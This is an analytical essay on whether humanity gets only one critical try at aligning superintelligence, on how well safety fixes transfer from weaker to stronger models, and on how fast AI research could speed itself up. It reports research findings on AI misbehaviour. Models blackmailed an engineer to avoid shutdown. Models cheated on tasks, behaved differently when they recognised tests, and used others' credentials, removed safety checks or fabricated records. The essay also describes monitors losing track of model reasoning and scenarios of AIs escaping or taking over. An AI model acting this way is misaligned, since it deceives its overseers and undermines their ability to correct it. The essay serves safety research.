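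AIs might also disempower humanity without cooperating, if many of them seized power within a short period. The trigger could be a war, as in Christiano's account of influence-seeking AIs, or a visible rebellion by one AI. Carlsmith thinks it is highly unlikely that they would all act at exactly the same moment without coordinating, though a reader objected that almost any external event could serve as a signal. Blocking communication between AIs wouldn't prevent an uncoordinated takeover, so it is harder to avoid than a coordinated one. A gradual takeoff wouldn't remove this critical try, because the danger comes from how much power AIs hold by then, regardless of how they gained it.

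Finally, AIs might seize power separately over a longer period. One might escape from a laboratory and another in a different country six months later, which would give people six months to deal with the first. If ten AIs escaped in a year and people needed a month to contain each, fewer than one would be loose at a time on average (10/12 ≈ 0.8). If people needed a year for each, about ten would be loose. A gradual takeoff can therefore remove this critical try, but only if it also takes a long time. Small steps every few weeks would leave little time to contain anything.

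Another reader thought Carlsmith's definition was too narrow, because people could lose control before any AI had a decisive advantage. They might, for example, hand much of their research to AI and then be unable or unwilling to stop the process when it went badly. This is closer to the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require a sudden jump either.

### Collier, Harms and the meaning of "one shot"

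Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier argued in her review that this claim assumes, without saying so, that today's AIs are too different from superintelligence for anyone to learn from them. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she wrote, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

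Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that earlier work can be relevant even if there is only one try. Suppose astronomers detect an asteroid heading for Earth so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt. Harms thinks Yudkowsky considers current alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant.

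He compares the gradualist hope to a role-playing game in which players practise on weak enemies before they meet the boss. He sees some truth in it and favours a long, slow period of studying AIs that are not yet very dangerous. But if a weak AI tries to take over and fails, developers still have no experience with AIs strong enough to succeed. He adds that the first dangerous AI might also be the first to scheme seriously, though he says it also might not be.

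Harms is right that practice doesn't count as a try at the real task, just as a student who has passed nine practice exams hasn't yet sat the real one. Collier needs to show instead that the practice will be similar enough to the real task to make success likely. Continuity in AI progress supports that claim but doesn't guarantee it.

Her answer beneath Harms's essay came closer to this. She withdrew her suggestion that the book depends on a runaway intelligence explosion, but still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, because it claims that everyone will die and that no current plan can work. She would have agreed with a book that said there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. She wrote that gradual progress gives people a strong argument that they might be fine, though it doesn't show that they definitely will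 be.

Collier also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. The biologists she had spoken to doubted that an AI could do the bioengineering these scenarios describe without many slow experiments in real laboratories. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone. In that range, the outcome depends on how people and their own AIs respond. If she is right, the critical try comes later than the book suggests and people have more time to prepare, but it still comes if AIs eventually become more capable than that.

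In what appears to be his reply, Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone. He also rejected the easy defence that the book only predicts disaster with today's alignment techniques. He wrote that the danger depends on how good the techniques will be when somebody builds superintelligence, which is hard to know in advance. By the end of the exchange, both thought that AI could be very dangerous without a jump and that the book hadn't shown disaster was certain.

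### Whether Sable's story contains a jump

Collier and other readers also argued about the story the book uses to illustrate a takeover. In the story, a company called Galvanic has an AI named Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new technique called parallel scaling. Sable finds a way around its safety training, escapes and eventually takes over. Collier said Sable wakes up with a completely new ability and desire to escape, which looked to her like a jump. Harms said the story deliberately leaves out any intelligence explosion until after Sable has won.

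One commenter disputed nearly every sentence of Collier's more detailed summary. The commenter said that earlier AIs in the story had already thought about how to avoid retraining, and that Sable was merely the first clever enough to succeed. Some AI has to be the first in any continuous story, the commenter argued. The commenter counted three technical advances behind Sable and compared them to those separating GPT-5 from GPT-4, such as training on large amounts of AI-generated data, but granted that real events would probably look a bit more continuous.

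Collier replied that if Sable only does more of what existing models do, the lessons developers learned from those models ought to help contain it. She was also unconvinced by the book's contrast between an AI's "deep" capabilities and the "shallow" tricks that restrain it, because describing them this way assumes the tricks will fail without showing how real safeguards will perform.

A third commenter noticed that the break in the story comes when Sable starts to think in new concepts and the company's monitoring can no longer follow. That could happen without any gain in ability. For example, a monitor with no sense of humour might read the thoughts of an earnest model. If the model learns sarcasm, its words change meaning and the monitor doesn't notice. Oversight can therefore fail suddenly while ability rises smoothly. This answers part of Collier's objection, because the safeguards could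 still fail at a single point even if the earlier lessons were relevant. But developers might well see the same fault in a weaker model first, and a story isn't evidence of how often they would.

### Two Mars missions and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He takes his examples from spaceflight and war.

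NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could send it software updates by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. Yudkowsky concludes that being able to send corrections doesn't make a distant spacecraft as easy to repair as a car, because the system for receiving them can itself break.

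In 1993, NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, built up over the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but its tests had not reproduced those exact conditions. This knowledge didn't prevent the failure, but Yudkowsky says it helped, and that the probe would have failed much sooner without it.

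France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its generals calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give them time to send troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses this to answer people who take comfort in continuity. The invasion was continuous, as one battalion crossed the border after another, but France couldn't study the first battalion and rebuild the line before the next arrived. France could lose a skirmish and fight another, but it got only one try at the war. (Some commenters corrected the history. The line was supposed to push any German attack into Belgium, and it did, but the French army then lost the battle.)

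These examples are convincing evidence that a failure can be irretrievable without any jump. They are weaker evidence about how often single tries fail, because Yudkowsky picked three failures. The moon landing was also hard to get right the first time, and it succeeded. One commenter observed that Germany also had only one try at the war with France, and its gamble worked. A single try is especially dangerous when the task is very hard or when the tests differ greatly from the real thing.

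Yudkowsky gives a separate reason to expect AI tests to differ greatly from the real thing. Every experiment that people can survive involves an AI that couldn't kill them, and the AI may know it. Lending someone ten dollars won't tell you whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worth it. The borrower doesn't need to get smarter between the two loans to act differently. This supports his fourth premise even without a sudden jump in capability, but only for AIs that understand their situation and already want something they would have to seize power to get.

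### The dispute over how much transfers

One commenter thought Yudkowsky's essay missed the real disagreement. The critics it seemed to be answering, including Christiano, mostly accept that there is a first critical try. They disagree with Yudkowsky about how much of what people learn beforehand will carry over, and nothing in the essay could settle that. Yudkowsky does address this when he says that the step to superintelligence will obviously change more than the step from NASA's test chambers to space did, but he treats the opposite view as too stupid to need much of an answer.

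Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism was one of those under discussion, thinks that each level of AI ability carries some probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks people can change that probability substantially by preparing with weaker AIs, for instance by using them for alignment research or to strengthen the world's defences. How much it changes depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time and how similar those AIs are to the later ones. He thinks Yudkowsky seldom engages with the best reasons to expect such work to help.

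Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he has always asked whether people will learn *enough*, and that critics keep misreading this as a claim that people will learn nothing. One defender compared him to a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent and is told that she is underestimating the importance of sales. Another commenter reread Yudkowsky's list, *AGI Ruin*, and concluded that Christiano had exaggerated its position only mildly. The list does say that people can gather information from weaker systems, but it is extremely negative about the value of that information. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay states his position more carefully, but Christiano was responding to the list.

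Gradualists who take comfort from small steps also need to explain how the earlier steps make the later ones safer. One commenter wrote that if you fear a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. Optimists have proposals, such as using each aligned AI to help supervise the next. Whether these work depends on how well results from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones.

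### First try or last try

Kokotajlo, commenting on the same essay, defined "first" and "critical" separately. A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and it is more of a first the more it differs from earlier tries. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first, whereas sending new astronauts up in a kind of capsule that has already flown ten times is hardly one.

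Kokotajlo thinks aligning superintelligence will be critical and fairly new however carefully developers test, partly because an AI may be able to tell a test from the real thing. He asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that engineers can't inspect, which is set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are aboard. No number of successful tests would show what the software does at 0. But he also explains how developers can make a try less new, by running very realistic tests that the AI can't recognise as tests, and less critical, by adding monitoring and backup defences. A gradual takeoff gives them more opportunities to do both.

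It might be clearer to say "last try", although the term only fits a try that fails. A failed critical try is certainly the last one, whereas it is debatable how far it is a first. "Last" also avoids the suggestion that developers will arrive with no relevant experience, which Christiano and Collier objected to. After a successful try, somebody will probably build a more powerful AI that also has to be aligned, so Kokotajlo expects several critical tries. Two independent tries that each had a one-in-three chance of failing would have about a 56 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − (2/3)²).

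If tries keep coming, the risk has to fall quickly. Suppose the first critical try has a 1/2 chance of failing, the next 1/3, the next 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving N of them is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1),

which is about 9 percent after ten tries and keeps falling towards zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival is (N + 2)/(2N + 2), which is about 55 percent after ten tries and never falls below half. In general, if the tries are independent and none is certain to fail, there is some chance of surviving all of them only when the individual risks add up to a finite total. A gradual takeoff may involve more critical tries than a jump does, each of them closer to the last. It is safer only if the risk of each try falls by enough to make up for their number, or if an early success produces AIs that can reliably align everything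 after them.

### What follows without a jump

If people build AIs that can overpower humanity, they will at some point depend on the AIs' aims, which they will have tested only in safer conditions, and a bad enough mistake will be permanent. This part of Yudkowsky's argument holds however fast AI improves. Gradual progress might prevent any single AI from gaining that power, but it is much less likely to prevent AIs as a group from gaining it.

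Having only one try makes failure likely only if the lessons from weaker AIs are insufficient. A jump in ability is one possible reason they would be. Another is that AIs behave well until they are strong enough to win, which can happen even if their abilities grow smoothly. Collier is therefore wrong if she means that the case for likely failure must include a jump in ability. She is right that the permanence of failure, even together with NASA's accidents, doesn't come close to proving that failure is certain. To establish that failure is nearly certain, Yudkowsky would have to show that almost nothing developers could learn beforehand would be enough, and a very large jump would make that easier to show.

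## What can be learned from weaker systems before the dangerous ones

Suppose a company sells an AI bookkeeper that sometimes deletes the records of payments it got wrong. An auditor notices the missing records, and engineers discover that training rewarded the model for tidy accounts. They change the reward, and the next, more capable bookkeeper keeps honest records. The company learned from its weaker system because four things happened:

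1. The failure occurred in a system too weak to do irreparable harm.
2. Somebody noticed it.
3. The engineers found its cause.
4. The repair still worked in the next generation.

When progress is gradual, each generation of systems resembles the one before, so failures are more likely to appear early, in weaker systems, and fixes are more likely to keep working in later ones. Gradual progress doesn't by itself help anyone notice or explain a failure, although a slower takeoff would give people more time to investigate.

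Developers can learn only from failures they survive, but Carlsmith points out in another essay that they can test an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can test a person, by running it through a huge range of situations and changing one detail at a time. As AI improves, however, fewer tests are safe. For instance, an AI that was extremely good at manipulating people might be dangerous to talk to for long.

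### A toy model of feedback

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much depends on each step. Suppose the first AI able to overpower humanity would have a 90 percent chance of failing fatally if developers had learned nothing from earlier systems. In each safe generation before it, developers notice 80 percent of the remaining problems and find the cause of 75 percent of those, and half of their repairs last. They therefore remove 30 percent of the remaining risk with each generation (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30). After ten generations, the risk is about 2.5 percent (0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.025).

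Now suppose that a fifth of the risk comes from failures that appear only at the critical level, perhaps because an AI has no reason to misbehave until it could win. Work on weaker systems doesn't reduce that fifth, which is 18 percentage points. After ten generations the risk is still about 20 percent (0.18 + 0.72 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.20), and more generations can't bring it below 18 percent.

| Safe generations | No failures appear late | A tenth appear late | A fifth appear late |
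|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 11% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 9% | 18% |

If P is the starting risk, s is the share of failures that appear late, and r is the share of the rest that each generation removes, the risk after n generations is P[s + (1 − s)(1 − r)ⁿ]. If a fifth of the failures appear late, ten more generations reduce the risk only from 20 to 18 percent. Halving the late share reduces it by 9 percentage points.

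More generations do reduce the risk from poor repairs. If no failures appear late but only a quarter of repairs last, the risk is about 18 percent after ten generations and 3.5 percent after twenty. So people who think developers are merely slow to learn should want more generations, but those who think some failures stay hidden until the end should expect little from them. The model also understates the risk, because it assumes that developers never introduce new problems when they change how they train.

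Researchers can try to expose late failures early by staging the situation that would trigger them. They might give an AI bookkeeper access to what looks like an unguarded bank account and see whether it takes the money. This kind of test, called a honeypot, only reduces the share of failures that appear late if the AI treats the account as real.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A honeypot of this kind led to one of the best-documented repairs. While training its Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic for the first time ran alignment tests on a model still in training, and found several kinds of misbehaviour. In one fictional scenario, models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, with Claude Opus 4 doing so in up to 96 percent of runs.

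Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations for a model's misbehaviour in a blackmail scenario. Either the later stages of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model had learned it from its original training text and the later stages had failed to remove it. When the researchers ran a reduced version of their alignment training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly and then stopped falling, which pointed to the second explanation. Nearly all of the alignment training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model had tools and could act.

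The researchers tried the obvious fix of training a model on situations very similar to the tests, using only responses in which it had behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they rewrote the responses to include reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent. They got the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data by training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This training looked nothing like the tests, and it also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit.

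Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but the test can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. A company that relied on the blackmail test alone would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 no longer misbehaved.

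Researchers have also traced misbehaviour to a model's internal workings. Training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in many others. OpenAI found an internal pattern that became more active when this happened, and could improve or worsen the model's behaviour by turning the pattern down or up. Its paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports the same broad misbehaviour when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers.

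### Whether repairs hold in stronger models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest direct test of transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). The agents read the research literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about half an hour of training for each attempt. They could not copy a stronger model's answers.

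According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what gradualists have in mind, with a weaker AI helping to align its successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 percent.

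This is encouraging, but the two models scored almost the same on an index of general ability, 156 and 158. The 65 percent also comes from the same audit whose scores Sonnet 5 was working to improve, and the researchers had told it which ten failures to look for. They point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to work on. They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

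Other fixes developed on weaker models have failed to work on stronger ones. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher, much as people may one day have to train AIs more capable than themselves. The study measured how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best achievable performance each method closed. On a pair of small models, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent after five more days. The agents' best method then produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. Anthropic cautions that it tested only one method there and used simple scoring, but also says that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models they work on.

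OpenAI also got disappointing results from a method that other researchers had used to improve models' behaviour, which was to train them on stories and articles about well-behaved AIs. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 such documents, a second on documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. On realistic tasks where the copies acted as agents, their behaviour was indistinguishable on average.

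Anthropic had better results with stories about admirable AIs when it combined them with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow. Together, they reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, and in another the benefits of this kind of training lasted through further reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Anyone predicting whether such a repair would survive in a new model would have had little evidence to use.

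Passing today's safety tests may not predict much about how a model behaves after further training either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares models' scores on seven safety benchmarks with their tendency to learn harmful behaviour in later reinforcement learning. Most of the scores did not predict this tendency. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which did so only where the harmful behaviour depended on guessing what the user wanted. A benchmark seems to predict only failures that arise in the same way as the ones it measures.

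### When the AI recognises the test

All these results depend on tests, and AIs are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved.

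In a follow-up that OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for when in training the remarks began. During one part of o3's training, which was meant to improve its abilities, the proportion of alignment tests in which the model made these remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. This part came before any safety training and included no alignment tests, so nobody had taught the model to look out for them. Reasoning about tests, rewards and oversight has increased similarly in more recent training runs.

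Safety training did not reliably remove this reasoning. In one test, both the reasoning and the misbehaviour had almost disappeared by the time OpenAI released the model, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down. An AI can also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool could distinguish tests from ordinary use based on the internal activity of six open models. Given one prompt of each kind, the tool would identify the test more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

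The usual fear is that an AI will behave better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an example from November 2026. The author gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated 34 percent of the time. When the author added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Four days earlier, the author had written that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative.

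Awareness of being tested can also make an AI look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The study compared how well the models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real cases.

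The models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings. They succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen tested only six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately. Still, their result suggests that developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

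More realistic tests are the natural remedy, and they have helped. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a test environment in which models could not reliably distinguish replayed real tasks from the originals. It found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models. However, the scenarios that tested safety were still somewhat recognisable, and the institute warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of succeeding. OpenAI has also found that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next, Infobae reports.

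### Reading the AI's reasoning

If tests become less reliable, developers can still read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model doing bookkeeping writes "delete this before the audit", it reveals its misconduct even if the accounts look correct. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

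The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. Astra was more likely to stay within its authority, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra may well behave better, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of this if the monitors can see less.

Developers have some control over how readable a model's reasoning is. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could follow how their models reason. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

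### Early warnings or weakening instruments

An optimist can point out that people found every failure described here while it was survivable, roughly as gradualists predicted. Anthropic caught blackmail in a fictional scenario, explained it and then eliminated the behavior in that test. Researchers noticed evaluation awareness while models still wrote about it openly, so they could study it and start building better tests. OpenAI's automated audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing safety checks and fabricating records. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) acknowledges that some failures will escape every laboratory test, but developers can find those by studying how users respond.

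A pessimist can answer that the list contains only the failures people found, and that the tools for finding failures work less well as models improve. Suppose that in the toy model no failures appear late, but the share of the risk that developers can remove falls by a fifth with each generation, from 30 percent to 24, then to about 19, and so on. After ten generations the risk is about 20 percent, nearly the same as if a fifth of the failures had appeared only at the end, and it never falls below about 17 percent however many generations follow.

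Handing alignment research to AI could hide alignment failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even AIs doing the research honestly could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next generation, which is worse than knowing they had failed. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study weren't always honest, and monitors caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

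Developers found and repaired real failures over the past two years, which fits the optimist's account better than the pessimist's. However, behavioural tests and written reasoning, two important means of checking a model, are becoming less reliable, as the pessimist argues. Tools that read a model's internal activity might compensate, because they don't depend on what the model writes, but nobody has shown that they can do so for the most capable models.

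Forecasts could give researchers some idea of how many failures appear late. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict each generation's failures from what was known about the previous one, and checking the predictions against past generations. If such forecasts often missed serious failures, developers would have reason to doubt that they could foresee a dangerous system's failures. Accurate forecasts would reassure developers about most kinds of failure, but not about those that appear only at the critical level.

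## How much research time each scenario leaves

Developers who discover a serious failure in an AI system that isn't dangerous have to understand and fix it before a dangerous system arrives. Hiring more people speeds up some research, but other research takes years whatever the budget, because each step depends on the previous result.

### Work that more people can't speed up

Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, uses a simplified example to explain why he worries most about calendar time. Suppose that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are parallel research, which divides into separate five-year jobs that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 are serial research, made up of four projects that each take 25 years no matter how many people join. If general AI is 26 years away, the serial projects finish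 with a year to spare. If someone brings general AI forward by two years, those projects would not finish in time, even if that person also completes all the parallel research.

Soares was responding to researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helps alignment even more. They might add that alignment will attract much more money and talent once powerful AI is close. Soares replies that this would supply many more researcher-years but hardly any more calendar years. A commenter asked whether building general AI also needs long serial projects, since speeding up only the parallel work would not make it arrive sooner. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks little of that serial work remains. If so, extra money and talent could be enough to finish building general AI but not to solve alignment.

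Researchers can study how existing models behave mostly in parallel, since a thousand people can observe a thousand behaviours at once. Soares thinks the serial part of alignment is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years rethinking the basics. A field can also develop around a slightly wrong framework, which lasts until younger researchers learn its techniques and then replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many researchers work on it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is also partly serial, because someone has to find a good way to read a type of network before others can apply that method widely.

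Another commenter objected that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up greatly in wartime. One reply was that engineers can divide up a well-specified problem, but alignment isn't well specified yet because nobody knows what solving it would involve. This is a good answer if alignment needs a general theory. But Anthropic traced and removed its models' blackmail behavior without a general theory, so at least some alignment work already resembles engineering. Another commenter suggested that a practical craft of alignment might be enough if it always stayed ahead of the next system and AIs helped extend it.

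Extra researchers can make serial work more likely to succeed without making it faster. Suppose researchers pursue 100 independent approaches at the same time, and each takes 30 years and has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994), but nobody has the answer until year 30.

### From a growth model to a window

The time available for research on powerful but still safe AI depends on which events mark the start and end of that period. For alignment, the most useful period to measure would begin with the first AI similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn something from it, and end with the first AI able to overpower humanity. Forecasters have mostly chosen other start and end points.

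| Forecaster | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI can do 20 percent of jobs, by economic value | AI can do all jobs | About three years |
| Christiano | AI makes the economy grow by 50 percent a year | AI makes it grow by 100 percent a year | Years |
| Soares | The first rudimentary general AI | Not specified | A handful of years, with luck |
| A commenter on Soares's note | AI about as clever as a "village idiot" | AI as clever as von Neumann | At least a few years |

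These similar-looking estimates measure different things. Davidson's three years begin when AI can do only a fifth of jobs, and those early systems might be too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. The period ends when AI can do every job, but such an AI may still be unable to overpower humanity.

A commenter on Soares's note would measure research time from when researchers understand the basic shape of the AI they are going to build, and thought that each doubling of the time from then until strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. Another commenter expected that time to be negative, reasoning that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of.

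Other models start at the point when AI takes over AI research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* explains that a feedback loop makes progress accelerate only if each doubling takes less time than the last, despite being twice as large.

Whether that happens depends on the returns to research, usually called r. Software efficiency is how much AI ability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and r is the number of times that efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r is 1 if doubling the input doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

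Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that research input is measured as the total done so far. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. If r is 2, it needs only about 1.41 times as much research (the square root of 2), so they finish it in 71 percent of the time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster whenever r is above 1.

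If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before, the whole series ends after about 13 months:

4 + 2.8 + 1.96 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 13.3

Some physical limit would stop real software before it became infinitely efficient, but ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would fit into those 13 months. The first five would take 11 months and the next five less than two months. The tenth would take about five days. A safety team that needed a month to evaluate each new system could keep up with only the first four doublings.

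The next table keeps the first doubling at four months and varies r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 40 months | 18 years |
| 1 | 100% | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 16 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 71% | 11 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 63% | 10 months | 11 months |

The first five doublings take a broadly similar time across values of r above 1, and the differences grow later. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as r. If it took a year instead of four months, every time in the table would triple.

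Nobody knows r well. Ho and Whitfill say that experts disagree about a software-driven explosion largely because studies of it have so far relied on flawed data and models. The limits of software are just as uncertain. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range they had simulated, and that they should therefore have given very dramatic explosions more probability.

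### Whether AI is already speeding itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated how strong this feedback is today. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers stopped adding people and chips.

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. They assumed that research effort and software efficiency had both been tripling each year, so the returns to research were about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point (ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15).

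Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about 47 percent, so the feedback would fade without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per point to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

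The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold each year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculated. But technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain works out to about 4 percent per point. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's contributors call the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

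A system could also cross the threshold unnoticed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a system can start amplifying its own progress before any acceleration is visible. For example, if each doubling took 98 percent as long as the last, the tenth would still take 83 percent as long as the first (0.98⁹ ≈ 0.83). Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, so a burst of new models doesn't prove that self-amplification has begun. And if organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company's research is.

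Researchers use AI far more than they did. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, drew attention to an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. This shows how much OpenAI is willing to pay, but not how much faster the research goes.

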